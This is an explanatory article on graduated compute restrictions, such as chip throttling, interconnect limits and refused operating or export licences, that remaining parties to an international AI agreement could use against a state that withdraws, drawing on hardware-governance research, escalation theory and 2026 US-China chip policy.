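# Graduated compute restrictions as a response to withdrawal from an AI agreement

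## Leaving an AI agreement and restricting compute by steps

Graduated compute restrictions are a proposed way for states to respond when one of them announces that it is leaving an international agreement on artificial intelligence. The remaining parties would slow down or switch off some of the AI chips in the withdrawing state, wait for its reaction, and go further only if it carried on. The alternative is a full shutdown, in which they disable at once every AI chip in that state that they can control. Both ideas depend on technology that mostly hasn't been built and on a kind of treaty that no government has signed.

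An AI agreement, in this context, is a treaty or similar commitment between states that limits how they develop or use advanced AI.

### What an agreement would limit, and why chips matter

Proposals differ over what states should promise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how governments could verify three commitments: declaring where a state's AI chips are, not using known chips for a training run above an agreed size, and submitting for testing the same model the state trained or uses. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add some that are more ambitious. States could cap their total data-centre capacity or the measured abilities of their models, promise to share leading models, or give each bloc a veto over the others' AI development.

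Most of these promises concern compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A limit can apply to a total, such as the FLOP used to train one model, or to a speed, in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them at full speed would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the total at which the European Union's AI Act normally begins to impose its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of full speed, so a month or more is more realistic.

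Chips are easier for governments to regulate than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hard to count. Chips are physical objects, and few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the supply is. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used in the most powerful AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government can therefore start tracking new AI chips at a handful of sites.

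Existing chips are harder to restrict. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which could match about 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China in general and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Analysts using satellite images can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (some 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. The remaining parties could therefore restrict only the chips they know about and can reach, and the effect of any step is limited by the share of the withdrawing state's chips that these make up. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes less strict over time.

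### Chips that need permission to run

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip) that reports on or limits the chip's use. In the version Aarne and Petrie describe, a separate security processor sits beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it.

Such a processor could check an operating licence, which is a time-limited, cryptographically signed permission for the chip to run. A licensing authority keeps a secret digital key, and each chip stores a matching public key that can be used to check signatures but not to forge them. The authority signs a short message that names one chip and an expiry date. The chip verifies the signature and runs until that date, then stops or slows down unless a new message has arrived.

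The authority can switch off a chip that needs an operating licence by not renewing the licence. A kill-switch requires a command to stop, which an owner may try to block, for example by cutting the network connection. If the owner of a licensed chip does this, the renewals can't arrive and the chip stops when its licence expires.

An export licence is a government's permission to ship new chips to a buyer abroad. Export licences for AI chips already exist, but they give the exporting government little physical control over a chip once it has arrived. An operating licence, by contrast, would give it that control for as long as the chip ran.

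The effect of restricting chip licences depends on who must sign them. Aarne and Petrie consider an arrangement in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so all of them would have to agree before any user's chips were disabled. They offer this as a protection against abuse. Elsewhere they consider a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the others' compute. The choice becomes decisive when a major power leaves the agreement. Under the first arrangement, a withdrawing state that belonged to the licensing group could sign for its own chips, so the remaining parties could not disable them by withholding signatures. Under a mutual veto they could, but the withdrawing state could also stop signing for theirs.

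Published proposals differ in which of these controls they include. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the counts below show how many include each control that the remaining parties could use as a step.

| Control | Proposals that include it (of eight) | Step it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the links between chips | 5 | Reduced performance: chips run, but work together badly |
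| Kill-switches | 4 | Regional disablement (stopping chips in some places only) or full shutdown |
| Licences that the firmware checks | 3 | Refusal of new operating licences |
| Limits on operations per second or on numerical precision | 2 | Throttling: fewer operations per second or in total |

Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, so the field favours monitoring chips far more than controlling them remotely. Only Scher and Thiergart list all four controls in the table, and their paper surveys possible methods and includes no treaty text. They wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of these methods would first need years of research, although they thought engineers could design and test one version of the security processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge only technical feasibility and set aside law, commerce and sovereignty, which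 a dispute over withdrawal would mostly concern.

### Withdrawal, breach and secret violation

A state withdraws from an agreement by openly announcing that it is leaving, normally with advance notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required six, and the Paris Agreement on climate requires a year. Until the notice period ends, the state is still a party and is bound by all its obligations. A breach, by contrast, occurs when a state that is still a party fails to keep one of those obligations. The state may breach the agreement openly, for instance by turning inspectors away, or hide the breach, which makes it a secret violation.

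Most writing on AI agreements is about secret violation. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state that wanted to cheat would do so covertly, for example by spreading one training run over many small data centres. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports chips as lost and moves them to a hidden site. In such cases the other parties must first find out what has happened. A state that withdraws openly has said what it intends and from what date, so the others have little to find out and must decide what to do before then.

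The notice period before a withdrawal takes effect can matter a good deal. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. In June, after talks with the United States, it suspended the decision one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. It left ten years later. A notice period gives both sides a deadline for bargaining, and if the remaining parties restrict compute in the first week, the withdrawing state still has time to reverse its decision.

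How quickly a state could leave in practice depends on how the agreement works. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that rely on verification, in which states prove to one another that they are complying, from agreements that build rules into the chips. Under the first kind, a state can leave overnight by no longer proving its compliance, and the others can drop their own commitments just as fast. Under the second, a state cannot leave overnight because no single state can rewrite the rules in its chips. It would have to make or obtain chips without the rules, which takes long enough for the others to react. Graduated restrictions need chips closer to those in the second kind of agreement, with a control that the remaining parties can still use after a state announces its withdrawal.

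The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, express particular concern that a country could join, build up its own AI chip supply chain, and then withdraw. The draft is therefore stricter about sales of chip-making equipment than about sales of chips, which wear out or become outdated within a few years. It also allows chip sales only to members. A country that withdrew would lose its supply of new chips even if it kept its existing ones, and the notes suggest that members could also stop renting computing power to non-members.

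In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two blocs, the first to leave an AI agreement improves its chance of winning an AI race, but both lose the agreement's protection against catastrophe. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning at 1.5 and losing at 0. If moving first gives it a 75% chance of winning, the expected value of leaving is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides, also valued at 0, lowers the value of leaving to about 1.01. If the state considers catastrophe even somewhat worse than losing the race, the value falls below 1. This fits Aarne and Petrie's conclusion that a perceived risk of about 10% could be enough to keep both sides in.

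In the same calculation, if compute restrictions cut the first mover's chance of winning from 75% to less than two thirds, leaving is no longer worthwhile, even for a government that ignores the risk of catastrophe. The value of zero for defeat is a simplification and the other values are illustrative, so the calculation does not predict how a real government would choose. It does suggest that a restriction could change a state's decision without crippling it, provided that the state was already close to indifferent between staying and leaving.

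### Where AI agreements stand at the end of 2026

No treaty in force allows one state to restrict the chips inside another. The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue that would next convene by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments' announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents side by side, are almost identical. Both mention exchanging views on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI, while Beijing calls it AI.

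The content has since expanded slightly. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a more general Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The reported terms include no cap on compute, no inspections and no rules for leaving.

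American restrictions on compute are unilateral and apply to sales and rentals. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time covering data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington adopted these measures against a competitor that had not withdrawn from any AI agreement they could enforce.

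The United States and Britain want different things from the G20, the group of the largest economies, on AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported in September that Washington would press the group to create no new bodies to oversee AI. Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes members will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at the November 2027 summit, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists his principles as control, transparency, independent verification of development, and wider benefits. The compact is still a British proposal, and the listed principles do not include a power over other countries' chips.

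Companies and scholars have gone further on limits than governments have. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers should not cross until they can show adequate safeguards, beginning with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) adds that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. The limits would bind developers, not states, but a state that held back alone would also lose ground. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on the development and release of frontier AI can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them. If they are right, one precondition of a treaty is achievable, but a power to act against a state that leaves would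 be a separate and much larger demand.

### Ladders and thresholds

The idea of pressure by steps comes from the Cold War. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, gave it its best-known form in *On Escalation* (1965). An escalation ladder lists measures, called rungs, in order of severity. Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs, from a crisis that is little more than show to all-out nuclear war without restraint or plan. He sorted them into seven groups separated by thresholds, such as the first use of nuclear weapons. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking about crises, and he allowed that governments could skip rungs or come back down.

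He also noticed that a state can escalate by doing more of the same thing, doing it over a wider area, or opening a second dispute somewhere else. Restrictions on compute allow all three. The remaining parties could throttle the same chips harder, extend regional disablement to more provinces, or add a measure unrelated to chips, such as a tariff.

Kahn places political and economic gestures on the second rung of his ladder and a worldwide embargo or blockade on the twentieth, the last before the nuclear threshold. Neither involves much shooting, but Kahn put seventeen rungs between them because an embargo of that size threatens so much of what a country lives on. By the same logic, switching off computers could be a mild gesture or one of the most severe steps below the nuclear threshold, depending on how many computers are switched off and what they were doing.

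The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that escalation tends to stop at conspicuous limits, because opponents who cannot negotiate openly can more easily settle on the same one. His examples included the Yalu River, the border between Korea and China, in the Korean War, and the absence of poison gas from the battlefields of the Second World War. A rule against all gas was clear without discussion, whereas allowing a little would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, and each side would have had its own answers.

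Schelling wrote about the limits that enemies arrive at without talking, which tend to be conspicuous ones such as borders. Some compute restrictions have a clear marker of this kind. A restriction on one province stops at its border, and a ban on new operating licences after 1 March has a date. A 30% cut in computing speed has no such marker, so if it became 35%, the withdrawing state would have to guess whether the change was an adjustment or a new step. But the parties to an AI agreement could write the percentages into the text years beforehand, and a figure that everyone has signed may be conspicuous enough to serve as a limit.

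Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an escalation ladder for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they argue that no great power would stand by while a rival used AI to gain lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The steps, in order, are espionage; covert sabotage, for instance by insiders who damage a training run; overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply; physical strikes on data centres; and wider hostilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) has since defended the idea against its critics. One objection, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that if data centres became highly resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and relying on it would be dangerously unstable.

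Compute restrictions would add steps below physical attack to this escalation ladder. Aarne and Petrie call their mutual veto through operating licences a "less explosive" variant of the MAIM standoff, and they do not expect states to use it often. Its value would be the leverage it gives a lagging state in negotiations. Unlike sabotage, the veto is open and usually reversible, because a chip that stopped for lack of a licence can restart when one arrives, while a burnt-out cooling system needs replacing. If the treaty provides for the veto, the withdrawing state accepted that possibility when it joined.

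A full shutdown's place on the escalation ladder depends on the measure. It ranks below a cyberattack on a single power plant in violence, but it could rank well above one in effect, since it would stop far more compute than any one act of sabotage, and the chips might be running a country's banks and hospitals as well as its AI laboratories. Officials in the remaining parties might judge the shutdown by its method and see a peaceful, lawful step, while the withdrawing government judges it by what the country has lost.

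Something similar happened in the dispute over chip exports. After the American measures of 16 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond if the two sides found no resolution, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in the article that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Beijing also had an obvious way to respond, because its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire within days. Both leaders nonetheless made a point of being cordial at the summit. In late November it was still unclear whether the dispute would escalate or ease.

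Graduated restrictions on a withdrawing state would raise the same doubt with higher stakes, because they would reach chips that the state already owns and depends on. A partial step might let the remaining parties communicate exactly how strongly they object, why, and that they will undo the step if the state returns. It might instead begin an exchange in which each side's response gives the other a reason to respond again, and neither side controls where it ends.

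## Throttling and reduced performance

The mildest restrictions leave the withdrawing state's chips switched on but make them less useful. The remaining parties could throttle the chips or reduce their performance. Throttling can take the form of a speed cap, which limits how many operations a chip performs per second, or a quota, which allows it a fixed total number of operations at full speed. Reduced performance removes one capability, usually the fast links that connect thousands of chips for a training run, without slowing the individual chips.

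A cap on a chip's speed and a quota on its operations can remove the same amount of compute. A chip that runs at half speed for 30 days performs as many operations as one with a monthly quota equal to 15 days at full speed. In principle the quota is less restrictive, because the owner can save operations for busy hours. How much the owner could save in practice depends on how the chip counts operations.

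### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out a procedure that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each operating licence is a small file with a serial number, the identity number of one chip, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 would use up in six or seven days. The check runs as follows:

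1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance has run out, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It confirms that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the authority's public key in the firmware.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the same file twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
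4. The allowance counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for one and does no computing until one arrives.

Whatever remains of a licence disappears when the chip loses power. An owner therefore can't stretch a quota by switching chips off at night.

Petrie wanted only to turn chips on or off, and chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them. They are a cruder measure for throttling because they track time rather than work. If engineers raise a chip's useful output from 35% to 45% of its maximum, the same number of cycles yields 29% more operations, and halving the cycles cuts the original output by only about 36%. A meter for floating-point operations would account for this improvement, but it would miss matrix multiplication with whole numbers, which AI chips can do on separate circuits.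 O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest metering several quantities together, which would also make tampering easier to spot.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, had published a broader scheme earlier in 2024, in a report led by Gabriel Kulp. It combines a licence, a meter and a "throttling action", the restriction applied to a chip without a valid licence. The action can remove or only weaken one function, such as moving data to and from memory, or all of them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip in RAND's design drops to 1% of its performance when its licence lapses. At 1%, an H100 is about as fast as a games console. It can still run small programs and accept a new licence, but 100,000 throttled H100s have the combined performance of 1,000 unthrottled ones.

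This fallback would make a smaller cut enforceable. The remaining parties cannot remotely slow a chip abroad, but they could offer a licence that permits half speed, and the owner would have a reason to install it because the chip would otherwise run at 1% speed.

A check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip, with each block controlling an essential part of the chip's work. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs a reply that is valid only for that number. The block verifies the signature and adds to its own usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the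 block's part of the work stops and the chip's results become faulty.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to an H100's transistor count. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. The design suits quotas better than speed caps because the blocks count operations but do not time them. An authority could imitate a speed cap by issuing small, frequent quotas, such as a daily quota that covers half a day of use at full speed.

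The two designs also differ in who could undo them. A chip with the firmware check accepts any newer firmware that its manufacturer has signed. If the manufacturer's home country withdrew from the agreement, its government could order the company to release a version without the check. The 2025 design builds the authority's public key into the circuit, where no update can change it.

### What a slowdown does to a training run

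Suppose a withdrawing state has 100,000 H100-class chips and gets 35% of their maximum output. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and the whole fleet performs about 3 × 10²⁴. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, then takes about 167 days. The next table shows how long the run would take under different speed caps, first if the remaining parties can restrict every chip and then if they cannot restrict 30,000 of them.

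| Speed allowed | All 100,000 chips restricted | 70,000 restricted, 30,000 out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 167 days | 167 days |
| Half | 333 days | 256 days |
| 10% | 4.6 years | 450 days |
| 1% | over 45 years | 543 days |

Chips that the remaining parties cannot throttle matter most when the cap is severe. If the state has 30,000 of them, tightening the cap from 10% to 1% adds only three months to the run, and shutting down the other 70,000 completely would extend it to 556 days at most. A cap of about 10% would achieve most of the available delay. These durations assume that the state obtains no new chips or better algorithms. If it halved the compute that the model needs, a half-speed cap would not delay the run past its original schedule.

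A restriction imposed during negotiations would probably last weeks, and over that time the steps differ less than they appear to in the table. A month at half speed delays the run by 15 days, and a month at 1% speed delays it by just under 30. Operators save a run's progress regularly, so they can continue from where it slowed or stopped. For a government that cares mainly about its next large model, the severe step therefore adds about two weeks more delay than the mild one.

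Throttling affects chips that answer users' requests differently, since a hospital, for example, can't wait until next month to read today's scans. Whether chips are limited to half speed or 1% could determine whether such services keep running.

### Why the same cut has uneven effects

In synchronous training, the usual method for the largest models, each chip works on its share of a calculation, the chips exchange results, and the next step begins only when the slowest chip has finished. If the remaining parties slowed 1,000 of the 100,000 chips to half speed, the training run would slow to about half its pace, even though the fleet would lose only 0.5% of its compute.

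The operator would soon notice, and could either remove the 1,000 slowed chips and continue with 99% of the fleet or keep them and give them half as much work. Operators of large clusters already replace failed chips routinely, so this extra leverage might last only hours or days. The remaining parties could prolong it by slowing a different set of chips at each licence renewal, but the operator would then struggle to distinguish the restriction from repeated hardware faults.

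Chips that answer requests work alone or in small groups, and one group doesn't wait for another. Slowing 1% of them to half speed reduces the service's capacity by 0.5%, and the operator can send urgent requests to the other chips.

The owner can also move work between chips, which limits how precisely a throttle can target a particular use. Suppose a state has 200,000 chips, half training a model and half running public and commercial services, and the remaining parties cap them all at half speed to delay the model. The state can move every chip to training, where 200,000 chips at half speed do as much work as 100,000 at full speed. The services shut down, and the model is delayed only by whatever efficiency the larger cluster loses. The government still decides how to use the remaining compute, and one that left an AI agreement to build a particular model may well put the model first.

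### Cutting the links between chips

Restricting the links between chips could be more selective, because large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, while most services need them only within a small group. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. A "fixed set" joins some chips into a pod with fast links inside it and very slow links to anything outside. An "adjustable cap" limits how many other chips each chip may communicate with, and a trusted authority can raise or lower that limit. The fixed set comes from the RAND report and would have to be in place before the dispute. The remaining parties could tighten only the adjustable cap after a state announces its withdrawal.

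Ansari mentions a proposal, arising from a US Commerce Department request for comments, to keep traffic outside a pod below 1 gigabyte per second. An H100 in a modern data centre typically has about 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Suppose each chip computes for 5 seconds and then exchanges 10 gigabytes with chips in other pods. At 50 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 0.2 seconds and the whole step takes 5.2 seconds. At 1 gigabyte per second, the exchange takes 10 seconds and the step takes 15, so the run takes nearly three times as long.

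Low-communication training can cancel this slowdown. Each pod trains independently and only occasionally merges its results with the others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research at Google DeepMind that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with comparable model performance. In the same example, each chip would exchange 0.1 gigabytes per step, and the restricted run would take 5.1 seconds per step, slightly less than the old method without restriction.

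That result may not carry over to the largest models. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and Ansari considers it unclear whether such methods can keep up. But a state under a link limit would have a strong reason to find out, so the limit would probably lose force fastest against the state it is meant to hold back. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends link limits only in combination with controls that track or limit total compute.

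Link limits also take less tampering to defeat than a speed cap. To undo a speed cap, the state must unlock every chip it wants to run at full speed. With link limits, O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could be enough to carry training results from one pod to another. Operators could also bypass the restricted links by sending data through the servers' ordinary processors, though this would be somewhat slower.

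Link limits also miss some of what makes AI more capable. Developers now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which uses chips in the same way as ordinary use of the model. A state that already has a strong trained model could run it at full strength under a link limit.

### What exists so far

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. These are the ratings that bear on throttling and reduced performance:

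| Control | Rating | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations inside the chip | Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires research and development; speculative politically | States may refuse to accept it even if it works |
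| Link limits in the data centre's own equipment | Near-term | Needs engineering, no fundamental research |
| Link limits inside the chip | Speculative | A concept without a clear route to production |

Other estimates are more optimistic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates firmware licensing as easy and possible within a year. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a first version in three months and a sturdier one in six. The disagreement is mostly about which opponent the licensing must withstand. Both sources accept that it resists physical tampering poorly, which may be acceptable if the aim is to make smuggled chips useless. A government with laboratories and control of the buildings that house the chips is much harder to stop.

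The H100 already has some of the necessary parts. It accepts only signed firmware, and it counts its own operations and the data that crosses its links. Ansari considers those counters the weakest basis for control, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and owners can access them through the firmware.

Ansari also argues that controls can be breakable, as long as breaking them leaves evidence for inspectors, as with the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections. That standard works while a state wants to appear compliant. O'Gara and colleagues use the term "openly adversarial" for an attacker who spends heavily and doesn't mind being discovered, and a state that has publicly left the agreement fits this description well. Evidence of tampering would hardly embarrass such a state, which could also have prepared the attack while it was still a member.

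The better protection against such a state is the number of chips. Ansari judges that even a government could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one by one with specialised laboratory equipment. But a firmware flaw or a back door added at the factory would work on all of them at once.

Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that its design, the sealed security processor, should be deployable by 2027 to be most useful, but that is a goal, not a forecast. Meanwhile, manufacturers keep selling chips without such controls, adding to the stock that the remaining parties could not throttle.

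Manufacturers have sold products with related features, such as Intel On Demand, which let customers buy licences that unlocked extra functions on Intel's Xeon server processors. The programme shows that a company can sell chips whose functions depend on a signed file, but its customers had chosen the arrangement and were not dealing with a foreign government. Intel has been quietly phasing the programme out and archived its public code in November 2025, according to 3DTested's *Intel quietly shelved the contentious "pay as you go" chip licensing program*, which relies on another technology site, Phoronix.

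Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is closer to a throttle. In 2021 the company designed some of its gaming cards to slow down when they detected a common kind of mining, so that more of the cards would go to gamers. Users eventually defeated the limit. Petrie's licensing check would be simpler in one respect, because it would not have to recognise what the chip is working on. A throttle that slowed only AI training would have the same recognition problem as Nvidia's limit, and the users trying to defeat it would have far more money than the miners had.

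The newest controls in commercial use monitor chips but do not slow them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which confirms the identity and location of their chips. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chipmakers track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. As described, neither measure includes a way to reduce a chip's performance.

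### Onset, reversal and false alarms

Throttling would take days to take effect, because a lower speed would begin only when the chip's current licence ran out. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop chips at once. Shorter licences would let the remaining parties act faster, but more network failures would then stop chips. Unless an adjustable link cap expires, an owner could keep the old cap by blocking the message that lowers it, which is also the weakness of a kill-switch.

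A full licence is enough to lift a throttle, although the chip cannot recover the operations it missed. Some tamper protection, however, permanently disables a chip by blowing microscopic fuses when it detects an intrusion, and a false alarm would have the same result. If each chip gave one false alarm in ten years, a fleet of 100,000 would have about 27 a day. During a dispute, the withdrawing state might reasonably suspect that some of those were deliberate.

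Whether the state could tell that a slowdown was deliberate depends on the method and the size of the cut. Chips slow down for ordinary reasons such as heat, limited power or a bad network cable, and these could explain a 5% reduction but not every chip dropping to half speed on an announced date. In the firmware design, a chip whose licence has lapsed produces an explicit error message, so the operator knows the licence is missing, but not whether the authority withheld it or the connection failed. In the design with many security blocks, a chip whose licence has run out produces faulty results, and without a separate warning its operator might first look for broken hardware.

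The remaining parties could easily remove most of this doubt. A licence is a signed file with room for other information, so it could include the permitted speed, the date of the change and the treaty article authorising it. The withdrawing state could then verify that the cut was official, which matters if the cut is meant as a signal.

Faults during a restriction are harder to deal with. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. Suppose the remaining parties have capped a state's chips at half speed and a storm cuts the electricity to a large data centre. When the power returns, the chips can't resume even at half speed until they have valid licences. If the owner has none in reserve, or if the design requires a fresh reply to each chip's random number, the data centre stays fully shut down until the remaining parties reply, even though they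 chose only a mild restriction.

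## Refusing new licences

The remaining parties could refuse the withdrawing state new licences instead of slowing its chips down. A government could refuse export licences, which would stop new chips from reaching the state but leave the installed ones running. This is the only kind of refusal possible today. An authority could also refuse to renew operating licences, which would stop each installed chip on the day its current licence ends.

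### What an export refusal costs

Refusing new export licences limits the growth of a state's compute. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the historical growth of American compute at about threefold a year. Suppose a withdrawing state's compute had been growing at that rate, entirely through imported chips. Ninety days after the refusal, it would have 24% fewer chips than planned and would have done about 13% less computing in that time. After a year, it would have two thirds fewer chips than planned.

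A state that makes its own chips would lose less from a refusal of new licences. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, while new American rules allowed China to buy up to about 890,000. If China had bought them all, a refusal would have removed about 70% of its new supply.

The installed chips would become outdated slowly. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their series on hardware-enabled guarantees, cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. An export refusal would therefore affect a state that left with a large and recent stock mainly in later years, long after any notice period had ended.

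### How Washington adjusts its export licences

American licensing of AI chips for China shows how finely a government can adjust this kind of control. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse such exports. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) explains that BIS now reviews them case by case, but only for chips below set performance limits, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS continued to presume refusal for the same chips sent to China from another country. An exporter must certify that its shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. A 25% tariff, which President Trump added the day after BIS changed its policy, works as a fee on the sales.

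Washington can change any of these settings without banning the trade or removing all restrictions on it. CNAS regards the 50% cap more as current policy than as a hard limit, since the administration can approve exports above it at any time.

BIS can also grant part of a request. By May it had allowed Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to buy 272,000 chips in total, according to records that a congressional committee released in November, which Eastland and Ford describe in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* adds that BIS approved everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD asked for, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips that Alibaba wanted.

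The November rule on rented computing, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), tightened the regime again. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides computing equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had already said it would not enforce.

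This makes export licences more like operating licences. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers computing used to train models for the restricted companies. But nothing in the chips enforces these requirements. If a data centre misses the February deadline, its chips will keep running, though it risks future export restrictions.

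An export licence also sets only an upper limit on how many chips arrive. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), and in November Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips without explaining why. CNAS suggests that Beijing's ambiguity about imports helps domestic producers such as Huawei keep growing. If a withdrawing state were already turning away foreign chips to help its own producers, refusing it export licences would add little pressure.

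### How quickly the installed chips would stop

Refusing to renew operating licences takes away compute that the state already has. Suppose N chips each hold a licence that lasts L days, with the expiry dates spread evenly, so that N/L chips reach theirs every day. If the remaining parties stop renewing, the share of chips still running after t days is

1 − t/L

and the last chip stops on day L. On average a chip has half its term left when the refusal begins, so the total compute left to the state is

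N × L / 2 chip-days.

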